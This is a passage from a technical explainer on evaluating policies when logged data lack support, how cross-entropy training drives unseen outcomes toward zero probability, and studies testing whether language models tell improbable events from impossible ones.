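These examples involve one choice per visit, but a robot may pass dozens of junctions on one trip. Suppose a new policy has a 2% chance of making an untried turn at each junction. It would then make at least one such turn on 18% of trips with 10 junctions and 64% of trips with 50. If we know only that each trip with an untried turn succeeds or fails, the worst-case range for the policy's success rate is 18 percentage points wide for the shorter trips and 64 for the longer ones.

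Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey this problem in fields from chemistry to climate science. They state that a single gap makes the old and new sets of trajectories "mutually singular", meaning that they don't overlap at all. This claim is too strong, because 82% of the ten-junction trips above contain only turns that the log covers. However, the log still can't determine the new policy's overall success rate without further assumptions.

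Long sequences also make practical violations worse. A common way to evaluate a new policy is to weight each logged trip by how much more likely it would be under that policy. The weight is the product of one factor per junction. Suppose the old policy turned left 10% of the time and the new one would do so 20%. The average squared weight is 1.11 for one junction but 1.11<sup>50</sup>, or about 190, for fifty. 10,000 logged trips then provide roughly as much information as 50 trips under the new policy.

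### Smoothness

One way to narrow the bounds is to assume that similar situations have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use a *Lipschitz* assumption, which limits how quickly the average outcome μ can change:

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Suppose robots have used a ramp only with loads of up to 10 kg, and 80% of the 10 kg trips succeeded. If the success rate changes by at most three percentage points per kilogram, it must lie between 65% and 95% at 15 kg. At 30 kg the range is 20% to 100%, and at 40 kg the assumption allows any success rate. If the logs cover many situations, each gives a range for the new one, and the true success rate must lie in all of those ranges.

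Khan and colleagues tested the method on clicks from Yahoo's front page in 2009. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so the researchers could discard records to imitate a selective policy, then check their answers against the full data. In the remaining records, users who seemed unlikely to click saw only articles that the researchers expected to do well. The new policies would show some of those users other articles too. Relying on a fitted model alone overestimated how often people would click. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds when 16.8% of the data points lacked support, and 91.5% narrower when 4.3% did.

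However, nobody can verify L where there are no data. Data from the supported region can show that a value of L is too small, as happened in another of their tests, which turned a dataset about yeast into a decision problem. With L = 1, the fitted outcomes obeyed the limit in 78.5% of runs with 1,000 records and in none with 3,000. With L = 5 and 10,000 records, they obeyed it in every run, and the bounds contained the true value, within a margin of 0.01, in 98.4% of runs. But L = 5 is a weak assumption, because it allows two cases that differ by 0.2 on one measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1, to have completely different outcomes.

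Khan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the decision. One of the Yahoo policies was guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% only if L was at most 0.5. Someone who knows the users can then judge whether an L that low is plausible.

Smoothness is least reliable near a physical limit. If the robot's motor stalls above 12 kg, its success rate at 15 kg is zero, outside the range of 65% to 95%. Walls and locked doors cause similar jumps, so assuming smoothness can make an impossible action look possible. The method also works only if the data include the action in some nearby situation. If no robot has used the ramp with any load, the bounds return to 0 and 100%, unless one also assumes that similar actions have similar effects.

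### Known structure

Knowledge of how the world works can narrow the bounds more sharply. If a heavier load never makes the ramp easier to climb, the success rate at 15 kg can't exceed the 80% at 10 kg, and the range shrinks from 65–95% to 65–80%. Khan and colleagues call this a *monotonicity* assumption and suggest using it in medicine, where average outcomes might change in only one direction as a patient's risk score rises. The motor's specification would settle the question by showing that the robot can't climb with 15 kg.

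A floor plan could do the same for route B. If it shows a wall, B always fails and the new policy's success rate is 56%. If it shows an open corridor, that rules out one reason for failure, but the success rate is still unknown because the corridor may be crowded or have a door that robots can't open. But such knowledge must come from outside the log and be kept up to date. If builders removed the wall last month, a log of robots on route A would not show the change.

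### Changing the question

Analysts often avoid the gap by asking a question that the data do cover. Petersen and colleagues list several ways to do this, including dropping some people from the sample and modifying the intervention. All of them produce an answer that the data can support, but to a question somewhat different from the original.

Sometimes the new question is also more useful. In *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments*, Stoltenberg, Janvin and colleagues (2025) studied whether anti-inflammatory drugs reduce patients' use of opioids. They compare adding the drugs whenever a patient receives opioids with withholding them at those times, while doctors do what they would have done anyway at all other times. A simpler comparison, between giving the drugs at every time point and never giving them, would require records of patients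 who received them regardless of their condition. Such records would be rare because treating patients this way is neither feasible nor advisable. The add-on comparison needs data on both choices only when patients receive opioids, and its answer concerns a policy that a hospital could adopt.

Readers may mistake the answer to the new question for an answer to the old one. Koo and colleagues simulated a policy that reduces one of two exposures by 30%. One method, *trimming*, dropped the cases where the policy led outside the well-supported region. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer for the remaining cases 91% to 97% of the time. On average, they contained the answer for the whole population only 37% of the time with 500 records, and this fell to 5% with 5,000 because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the answer for the remaining cases.

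A standard method that kept the original question but assumed positivity did better, though its intervals contained the right answer as little as 59% of the time when there was a structural gap. Koo and colleagues' method keeps the question and uses a smoothness assumption to bound the unsupported part. Its intervals contained the right answer at least 95% of the time in every main setting, though setting L to a quarter of its correct value reduced coverage to 93%. With a structural gap, the width of the intervals levelled off above zero as the sample grew, as expected from the two-worlds argument. With practical violations, the part of the width that came from missing support kept shrinking.

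They then applied the method to 259 women in California's Salinas Valley to estimate how lower pesticide exposure would affect the risk of high blood pressure. When they imagined reducing all seven classes of pesticide together by up to 20%, at least 97% of the resulting combinations stayed within the region covered by the data, and the standard method gave similar results to theirs. But farms tend to use several of these pesticides together, so a 20% cut in only one class, neonicotinoids, put nearly half of the women outside that region.

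The standard method indicated a lower risk of high blood pressure for cuts of 8% or more in neonicotinoids alone. The new bounds included zero effect for every cut of 12% or more. They excluded zero for cuts of 4% to 7% and of 11%, but these results are fragile because the sample was small, confounding probably remains, and splitting the sample, as the theory requires, gave intervals several times wider.

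## How does training push unseen outcomes towards zero probability?

Passive data can't show whether an unseen outcome is possible, but a trained model still assigns it a probability. That probability depends on the training objective and the model's design. The usual objective is *maximum likelihood*, which selects the probabilities that make the recorded data as likely as possible.

Suppose that robots at a hospital junction turned left seven times, went straight three times and never turned right. The likelihood of this record is

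p(left)<sup>7</sup> × p(straight)<sup>3</sup> × p(right)<sup>0</sup>

The last factor is 1 whatever the probability of a right turn, so giving a right turn any probability only takes it from the observed outcomes and lowers the likelihood. The likelihood is highest when the probabilities equal the observed shares of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

Neural networks usually minimise *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln p over the observed outcomes. This equals the negative logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of observations, so the probabilities that maximise the likelihood also minimise cross-entropy. Reserving 1% for a right turn would raise the average loss by only about 0.01. But if the model assigns right turns zero probability and a robot later turns right, the loss on that turn is infinite.

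Statisticians have long used *smoothing* to avoid such zeros. The simplest version adds one to every count before calculating the shares:

| Turn | Count | Maximum likelihood | Add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 | 0.70 | 8/13 ≈ 0.62 |
| Straight | 3 | 0.30 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 |

Smoothing gives the right turn 8% whether there is an open corridor or a wall on that side. It also works badly when there are many possible outcomes. If a language has 8,192 tokens and only two of them occur in ten observations of a context, add-one smoothing gives 99.9% of the probability to tokens that never followed that context. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists several later methods that reserve probability in other ways. One of them, *back-off*, uses a shorter context when an outcome was never observed in the longer one. A right turn at this junction would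 then get more probability if robots often turn right elsewhere.

### The push on each score

A neural network calculates a score for each outcome, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>v</sub> = e<sup>a<sub>v</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>w</sub> e<sup>a<sub>w</sub></sup>

Here a<sub>v</sub> is the score of outcome v. The probabilities are always above zero and add up to one.

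Training changes each score according to the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss rises as the score rises. For softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient on a score is

p<sub>v</sub> − (observed share of v)

The observed share of right turns is zero, so the gradient on their score equals their current probability. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so every step on this junction's data lowers the score.

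If all three scores start equal and the step size is 1, the probability of a right turn falls from 33% to 23% after one step, to about 0.07% after 1,000 steps, and to about 0.007% after 10,000. The push weakens as the probability shrinks, so the probability never reaches zero.

The gradient is the same whether the right turn is impossible (a structural zero) or possible but absent from the data (a sampling zero). *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that both kinds of zero occur in next-token data.

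Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, describe the same process in terms of rewards. Cross-entropy rewards the observed token and gives every other token a reward of zero. The other tokens receive no explicit penalty and lose probability only because the total must stay at one. Wu and colleagues then trained language models with extra rewards or penalties for unobserved tokens, depending on whether a token ranked among the model's top 100 guesses. The models spread their probability differently but reached similar average prediction losses, so a good average loss is weak evidence of how a model treats unlikely outcomes.

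A rare word is the wrong prediction at almost every position in a text, so training keeps lowering its probability. *Stop Jostling* (2026) calls this effect *marginalization* and finds that it may matter for rare tokens and for languages with little training text.

### What happens if training never stops

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proved where this push leads in a simplified language model. The proof first groups identical contexts and splits the loss into two parts:

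loss = entropy of the recorded next tokens + mismatch between model and record

The first part of the loss depends only on the data. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero only if the model's probabilities match the recorded shares in every context. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only if, in every context, the model assigns zero probability to the tokens that never followed that context in the data.

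Softmax can't produce a probability of exactly zero with finite weights, but it can get arbitrarily close. Thrampoulidis builds the weights from two components. One sets the right ratios between observed tokens, such as 7 to 3. The other raises the scores of all observed tokens in a context equally, which preserves those ratios and widens their lead over the unobserved tokens. Multiplying the second component by a growing number γ keeps the probability of unobserved tokens below a limit that shrinks in proportion to e<sup>−γ</sup>. Raising γ from 5 to 10 cuts that limit by a factor of about 148.

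Finally, Thrampoulidis shows that gradient descent does follow such a path. The weights grow without limit and the loss approaches its minimum.

The theorem has demanding conditions. Training changes only a *linear decoder*, the last layer, which converts each context's fixed *embedding* (a list of numbers representing the context) into scores. The data must also be *compatible*, meaning that one set of weights can reproduce all the observed ratios, and *separable*, meaning that one set can score observed tokens above unobserved ones in every context.

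Both conditions hold if the embeddings are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Large language models see far more contexts than their embeddings have dimensions, so this guarantee does not apply to them. However, Thrampoulidis notes that non-linear networks may need fewer dimensions.

Suppose "ward" always follows "The nurse sent the robot to the", and "laundry" always follows "The porter sent the robot to the". If both contexts have the same embedding, separability fails because the model must give them the same probabilities. With equal numbers of examples, the best it can do is give each word 50%, so in each context it gives half the probability to a word that never followed it.

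### How shared parameters keep unseen outcomes possible

In practice, related contexts have similar embeddings rather than identical ones. Suppose the embeddings of a nurse context and a porter context each have length 1, their similarity (the dot product) is 0.1, and "laundry" has a probability of 1% after each. With a linear decoder and a step size of 1, training on a nurse sentence that ends in "ward" lowers the score of "laundry" in the nurse context by 0.01. Training on a porter sentence that ends in "laundry" raises the same score by 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1, which offsets about ten nurse sentences that end in other words.

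This is how a network can give probability to new combinations, including impossible ones such as a right turn into a wall.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by adding tables to a small transformer, the type of network most language models use. The tables hold a learned vector for each recent sequence of two or three tokens, which lets the network adjust its predictions for one context almost independently of the others. They trained networks with and without the tables for multiple passes over the same text of about 50 million tokens.

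They then looked at tokens that followed a context in new text but never in the training text, which are certainly sampling zeros. In the plain network, the combined probability of these tokens rose from 1.3% to 6% over four passes, although each context's own examples pushed it down. In the network with tables, predictions for such tokens got worse. At 31% of positions in the new text, the next token had never followed its two-token context in training.

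A second experiment removed the training signal from a random 2% of three-token contexts after the first pass. In the plain network, the probability of continuations already observed in those contexts still rose from 22% to 39%, nearly matching the 41% in contexts that kept their signal. Most of the improvement therefore evidently came from training on other contexts. With the tables, the probability did not rise.

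After 20 passes, the loss on new text was 12.8 with both tables and 3.6 without them. The network with tables did worse than giving all 8,192 tokens equal probability, which would have produced a loss of 9.0. The network without tables did best after the seventh pass, then slowly got worse. *Early stopping*, which ends training when the loss on held-out text stops falling, would have avoided that decline.

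Yu and colleagues chose settings that made the effect easy to see, and most of their results come from one random seed. The effect also shrank more than tenfold as they increased the training text to about a billion tokens. It therefore matters most when developers train on a small dataset several times, as they often do in fine-tuning.

*Regularisation*, which penalises or limits large weights, also counteracts the push towards zero. In Thrampoulidis's model, a limit on the weights stops γ from growing indefinitely, so every unseen token keeps some probability. Like smoothing, this leaves some probability on impossible outcomes as well as possible ones.

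The benefit of sharing may fade with long training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained networks on 800 inputs, each with a colour, a shape and an irrelevant identifier. The correct answer was one of eight labels, such as "red circle", and the labels did not indicate that red circles and red squares had anything in common. After 30 passes, a network still represented inputs with a shared colour or shape as similar. By 10,000 passes this similarity had weakened, and inputs with different labels were becoming equally distant from each other. The change was strongest in the larger networks. The study measured the networks' internal representations in toy languages, not the probabilities of new combinations.

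### Rare valid sentences and ill-formed ones

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check whether a model underestimates the probability of rare ones. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem with an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output as the language to learn, because they could calculate the exact probability of every sentence it might produce. They then trained other models on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 new ones.

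The models underestimated the probability of new sentences, with larger errors for rarer ones. For sentences in the training data, the error almost disappeared by the fifth pass. Training on 30 million sentences without repetition reduced the error on new sentences, but the improvement levelled off.

LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by making up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, such as deleting a word or swapping two. The model overestimated the probability of the heavily edited sentences, most of which were ill-formed. Its probabilities must sum to one, so by underestimating rare valid sentences it had to overestimate others.

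Some underestimation was inevitable, because for sentences drawn from the true distribution, the average of ln(model probability / true probability) is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is negative for any imperfect model. The more informative results are that the error grew with rarity, that the models did not overestimate common sentences, and that ill-formed sentences gained probability. The edited sentences were not strictly impossible, since the original GPT-2 model also used softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability. LeBrun and colleagues add that their artificial languages were probably less structured than natural ones.

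Later work has measured how much probability models give to sequences that really are impossible. The program that divides text into tokens can never produce some token sequences. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removed these invalid next tokens from the predictions of two OLMo2 models. This lowered the loss by only 0.00029 per byte of text in the one-billion-parameter model and 0.00021 in the seven-billion-parameter model. The models had therefore given invalid tokens very little probability, and the larger model gave them less. But the tokens follow a fixed rule with examples throughout the training data, so it is probably much easier to learn than which described events are impossible.

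### The trade-off with only positive examples

Ordinary training text consists of sentences that people wrote, without a list of invalid ones. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies what a learner can achieve from valid examples alone, called *positive examples*. The learner has a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of valid strings, and sees random examples from one of them. A generator is *consistent* if it eventually produces only valid strings. It has *breadth* if it can eventually produce every valid string it has not seen.

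*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that a generator can easily avoid errors by repeating its training examples, or achieve breadth by allowing every string. But Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections of languages, no generator that writes one token at a time can achieve both consistency (avoiding errors) and breadth.

The difficulty shows up in a building with infinitely many numbered corridors, where either all are open or a wall blocks exactly one. The log will eventually include every open corridor. A planner that assumes all corridors are open is right in the first case, but if a wall blocks corridor 7, no entry in the log will ever correct the error. Another planner could always rule out the lowest-numbered corridor missing from the log. It will eventually settle on the right answer if a wall blocks corridor 7, but if all the corridors are open, it will always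 be ruling out an open one.

A record of one failed attempt to enter corridor 7 would correct the first planner. Kalavasis and colleagues show more generally that a learner given both positive and negative examples can achieve both consistency and breadth for any collection that can be written as a list. They see this as a reason to give language models human feedback after their initial training.

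The second planner misses only one corridor at a time, but other collections force larger losses. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier result by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any collection one can list, a generator can eventually stop making errors and still produce at least half of the target language. No better guarantee is possible, because the generator is not allowed to repeat its examples, which could make up the other half.

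Covering that half can still leave large gaps in parts of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region and finds that the best achievable share can then be anything from zero to one half, depending on the language. A generator that does as well as possible on one target language may have to do worse on another.

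Allowing some errors can help a generator cover more of the target language. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), which requires generators to cover strings in good time, finds that errors make this breadth possible and that a generator can make them rare but cannot eliminate them. Panigrahi and colleagues let the generator make errors indefinitely at a limited rate, and show that each increase in the permitted rate makes some additional collections of languages learnable. They also construct a collection for which allowing errors doesn't help. A generator can eventually avoid all errors while covering a negligible share of the target language, and no error rate guarantees a larger share.

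These proofs concern which strings a generator can produce, however small their probability. A softmax model with no cut-off can produce every string, so in this sense it always has full breadth and is never consistent. Applying the results to real models requires a threshold, such as the 1% that Vafa and colleagues used for taxi routes, or a theory of how often errors occur.

### Why a calibrated model gives weight to unseen facts

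*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a theory of one kind of error, which involves arbitrary facts that no general rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch and where. The model it considers is *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies on average. For example, when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

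If 20% of such facts in the training text appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate implies that about 20% of the facts in new text will be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. If there are 1,000 equally plausible false statements for every true one, nearly all of that 20% will go to false statements. Roughly a fifth of the statements of this kind that the model generates will then be false, even if the training text contains no errors.

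*Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions in this argument. The first is that some false statements are unavoidable once the missing mass exceeds an error term, which is small when false statements greatly outnumber true ones. The second is that the rate of these false statements roughly equals the missing mass.

The argument does not apply to facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, and it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala stress that false statements are not inevitable, because a model need not be calibrated. Training after the initial stage often reduces both a model's calibration and its false statements.

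Whether the 20% is a fault depends on how people use the model. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful even if nobody has written that sentence before, while a chatbot that makes up the whole sentence is probably stating something false. A model that gave every unseen fact zero probability would never make up the sentence, but it would also rule out a fifth of the true facts in new text.

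## Can language models tell the improbable from the impossible?

A softmax language model gives every sentence a nonzero probability. If it can tell the possible from the impossible, it should give possible sentences a higher probability than impossible ones, even when the possible ones are missing from its training text. Researchers have tested this with grammar and with descriptions of events.

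English grammar has gaps that look alike in the data but have different causes. "The meeting lasted one hour" is a normal sentence, but its passive, "One hour was lasted by the meeting", is not. The passive "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" is fine ("defenestrate" means to throw someone out of a window). Most English speakers have probably never heard either passive, yet they accept only the one with "defenestrate". Linguists call the problem of learning this difference *Baker's paradox*.

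The frequency of the two verbs explains part of it. Leong and Linzen (2026) note in *Manipulating language models’ training data to study syntactic constraint learning* that about one utterance in ten uses the passive. At that rate, someone who had heard "defenestrate" five times would still have a 59% chance of never having heard its passive. "Last" is far more common. In the 100 million words of web text that Leong and Linzen used, it occurs 723 times in active sentences with an object, so the same rate would predict about 80 passives. Their software counted four, including some it had misclassified.

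### Verbs without a passive

Leong and Linzen first asked English speakers to rate 140 pairs of active and passive sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. For verbs of duration such as "last", the passive scored 62 points lower than the active on average, compared with 9 points for verbs such as "push" and "drop". The gap was only 8 points for "emit", "radiate" and similar verbs, so ordinary speakers accept some passives that linguists had described as impossible.

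The researchers then trained five small networks of the GPT-2 type on the 100 million words, roughly the amount of language that a person meets by adolescence. For each sentence pair they calculated

gap = log P(active) − log P(passive)

The networks' gaps for the different verbs correlated with the human gaps at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler model that only counts sequences of up to three words reached 0.68, so the networks had learned more than how rare sequences like "was lasted by" are. On a broader set of 475 verbs, the networks' correlation was only 0.42, partly because the human ratings were less consistent. On this set, the networks overestimated how strongly "serve" and "fit" resist the passive and underestimated how strongly "last" and "lack" do.

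None of this tests Baker's paradox directly. The verbs with normal passives in the main test were all fairly common, so the high correlation doesn't show how a network treats a rare verb like "defenestrate".

To find out what the networks learn from, Leong and Linzen edited the training text and trained new networks on it. The original text had 1,146 passives of "drop". They removed all but 18, which gave "drop" the same ratio of actives to passives as "last", and did the same for 11 other pairs of verbs. The gap grew every time, by 2 to 4 points on the logarithmic scale. But in 11 of the 12 cases it stayed smaller than the gap for the verb they were imitating, so the ratio of actives to passives is only part of the evidence the networks use.

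Meaning may also matter. Some linguists think a verb can be passive if the action affects its object, and in "the meeting lasted an hour", the meeting doesn't affect the hour. To test this, Leong and Linzen put "last", "cost" and "resemble" into active sentences written for verbs like "drop", so that a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. This made the passives of "cost" and "resemble" more acceptable to the networks, but did not consistently do so for "last". The edits changed at most 9% of the occurrences of "last", because it usually appears without an object.

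The last experiment comes closest to the mistake of treating the unseen as impossible. Researchers invented a verb and added it to the training text in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. For some networks, it replaced verbs such as "murder" and "rob", which have ordinary passives. The more of these active sentences a network was trained on, the wider the gap in probability between active and passive became. Sentences with the new verb became more probable overall, so the passive seems to have become more probable too, but by less than the active.

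This is how a reasonable learner should respond if the speakers could have used the passive but never did. Here the passive was missing only because the researchers left it out, and the networks could not detect this. The effect of meaning was also the reverse of what the theory predicts, with a slightly wider gap for the verb that replaced "murder" and "rob" than for one that replaced verbs like "border" and "hear". The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the paper's summary describes it as support for the theory even though the paper's figures show the opposite.

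### Impossible events with familiar words

A learner sees a common verb hundreds of times, which gives it many chances to notice that the verb never appears in the passive. Most events are described less often. Few texts say who did *not* discover a cure, so a model has to judge an unfamiliar discoverer by its resemblance to familiar ones.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether resemblance misleads language models. Earlier tests had usually compared an impossible event with a typical one, so a model could succeed by recognising what is typical. Michaelov and colleagues separated three properties: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether its words belong to the same topic. One set of sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

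- "doctor" is typical and related to the topic.
- "patient" is possible and related, but not typical.
- "guest" is possible, but neither typical nor related.
- "medication" is impossible but related.
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

Each comparison used 154 English sentence pairs, and a model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability. The paper reports 35 models, though its list of English scores has 40. All were *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, not to answer questions. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the listed models.

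| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

When the choice was between "guest" and "medication", every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the related word usually influenced them more than any sign that the event was impossible. In a Mandarin version with 57 pairs, accuracy on this comparison ranged from 22% to 50%. One Mandarin pair compares a student who hung up a maths problem with one who baffled it.

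However, the models did have some information about what is possible, although relatedness could outweigh it. "Patient" and "medication" are both related to the topic and both unusual discoverers, and every model chose the possible sentence in at least 69% of such pairs. In pairs like "guest" and "stamp", where both words are unrelated to the topic, the lowest score was 68%. In a statistical analysis of the English pairs, relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected accuracy separately.

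More training made the problem worse in some models. Michaelov and colleagues followed Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The 6.9-billion-parameter version began at about chance. By the end of training, its accuracy rose from 42% to 99% for "doctor" against "stamp", but fell from 46% to 28% for "guest" against "medication". Larger models didn't do better on the hard comparison, and Gemma 2 9B, one of the newer models, had the lowest score in English.

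These results have a narrow scope. In every impossible sentence, a lifeless thing does something that only a living one can do, so the test doesn't cover physical or biological impossibility. The models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 14 billion parameters. Most importantly, the test compares the probabilities of sentences. A model that gives "discovered by the medication" too much probability might still answer correctly if someone asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

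### Comparing models with people

People don't always agree on what is impossible, so it helps to compare models with human judgements. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases with several endings each. For example, "bake a cake inside" can end with "an oven" (probable), "an air fryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) or "a sigh" (inconceivable). An impossible event breaks the laws of nature but could happen in a story, while an inconceivable one makes no sense in any world.

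The researchers asked 149 people to sort the phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and "nonsense", the label for inconceivable events. People agreed with the researchers about 96% of the time for probable events and 83% for inconceivable ones, but only 55% for improbable and 63% for impossible events. Much of the disagreement about improbable events came from people calling them probable. People called improbable events impossible only 7% of the time, and impossible events improbable 12% of the time.

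Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 92 for probable events, 46 for improbable, 5 for impossible and 4 for inconceivable. People therefore distinguished impossible from inconceivable events even though they considered both about equally unlikely. They must have used other information to separate the two, such as whether they could imagine the event.

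Hu and colleagues then measured the probability that five language models assigned to each ending, averaging over tokens so that long endings had no disadvantage. On average, every model ranked the four categories as expected, from probable to inconceivable. This included the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which is far smaller than most of the models that failed on "guest" and "medication".

The choice of sentences probably accounts for much of the difference. Michaelov and colleagues set relatedness against possibility, but Hu and colleagues did not. An air fryer is closely related to baking and a sigh is not, so relatedness often helps a model get the right answer on their phrases. Hu and colleagues also reported mainly averages over many phrases, which can be in the right order even when individual pairs are not. The probabilities of impossible phrases varied widely, although people rated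 nearly all of them close to zero, so a single probability threshold would misclassify many phrases.

The results show that the networks learn more than which phrases occur. Hu and colleagues compared them with a model that estimates probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text. The counting model could not separate the probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable phrases. A neural network trained on the same collection of text could, but it learned the distinction between improbable and impossible events later than the others. Children also learn this distinction late. Preschoolers can tell impossible events from ordinary ones but tend to call improbable events impossible.

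### What models represent internally

If a model has information about what is possible, its output probabilities may be a poor place to look for it. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked at the numbers inside the network instead. For each sentence they took its *hidden state* h, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes at the final full stop. They then calculated a direction v:

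v = average of [h(possible sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

To classify a new pair of sentences, they took the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with v and labeled the sentence with the larger result as the possible one. They made a separate direction for each pair of categories from the phrases about cakes and ovens, then tested the directions on sentences from other studies.

In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. This also held for sentences like those about the guest and the medication, which came from the same source as the English sentences in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. The directions worked less well in smaller models, where they did worse than sentence probabilities for one pair of categories.

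Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. They fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers about other events, then predicted the answers for the event they had left out. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
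|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Predictions based on sentence probability hardly change between cleaning a car and cleaning a cloud, while those based on the internal directions fall from 99% to 9%. This is the same model, Gemma 2 9B, that chose "guest" over "medication" in only 17% of such pairs, so that low score is weak evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Likewise, the taxi network trained on random walks had learned a better map than its routes suggested.

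But this evidence doesn't show that the models have a general concept of possibility. The researchers needed labelled examples to find the directions, so the labels determined which differences between sentences to look for. The direction between improbable and impossible events was also related to other properties, including how easy a sentence is to imagine and how grammatical it is, and a model could separate many pairs using a mixture of these. Lepori and colleagues changed a model's text by adding the directions to its hidden states, which suggests that the model uses this information, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

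Lepori and colleagues classify a medication that discovers a cure as inconceivable, while Michaelov and colleagues call it impossible. Success on these sentences therefore doesn't show that the directions can separate improbable events from physically impossible ones. That distinction was the last to appear as models became larger and were trained for longer. The evidence that the directions capture it on new material comes from a separate set of sentences, such as one about someone about to be born with two wings.

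### Why the probability of a text is not the probability of an event

A language model's training rewards it for predicting what people write, which can differ greatly from what happens. The frequency of an event in factual text depends on two things:

frequency in text ∝ P(event) × P(someone writes about it | event)

Suppose a hospital's robots get stuck on one trip in 1,000, and staff report half of these incidents but only one in 10,000 of the normal trips. A million trips then produce 500 reports of stuck robots and about 100 of normal arrivals. A perfect model of these reports would give "stuck" five times the probability of "arrived", although a robot arrives normally 99.9% of the time.

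People leave out what they consider obvious, which is called *reporting bias*. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) cites the example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe". An event can be missing from text because it is too common to mention, so its absence is not evidence that it is rare or impossible. Fiction has the opposite effect, because it describes things that never existed, such as dragons and spells.

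A language model can give an impossible sentence a high probability without being wrong about text. Articles about cures mention medication often and guests seldom, so "medication" may be a good guess for the next word even when it makes the sentence absurd. It is a mistake to use this probability to judge whether the event can happen. Training also lowers the probability of sentences describing events that people find too obvious to mention, as it does for sentences describing impossible events.

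Kamath and colleagues studied reporting bias in models that learn from captioned images. They expected captions to leave out where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what happens before or after, and what is absent. Someone who photographs a dog and a cat has no reason to write "there are no parrots". The researchers searched for relevant words in LAION-2B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, and checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions describe spatial relations, 0.1% use negation, 0.2% describe an order in time and 1.7% give a count, whereas the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

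Models did badly on tests of these four skills, with open-source models scoring an average of 54 percentage points below people. Using larger models, more captions or captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem, because people everywhere leave out much the same things. Giving caption writers different instructions worked better. For the same photographs, the instructions used for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many mentions of counts and spatial relations. Further training on captions written to include the missing information improved the models' results.

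The study measures reasoning about images, not judgements of possibility, but its result for negation is relevant to both. Captions almost never mention what is absent, so a model that learns from them gets few explicit negative examples. Other kinds of data can sometimes fill such gaps. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because everyone expects yellow, but a model that also sees images can learn the usual colour from the pictures.

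### Keeping "unknown" apart from "false"

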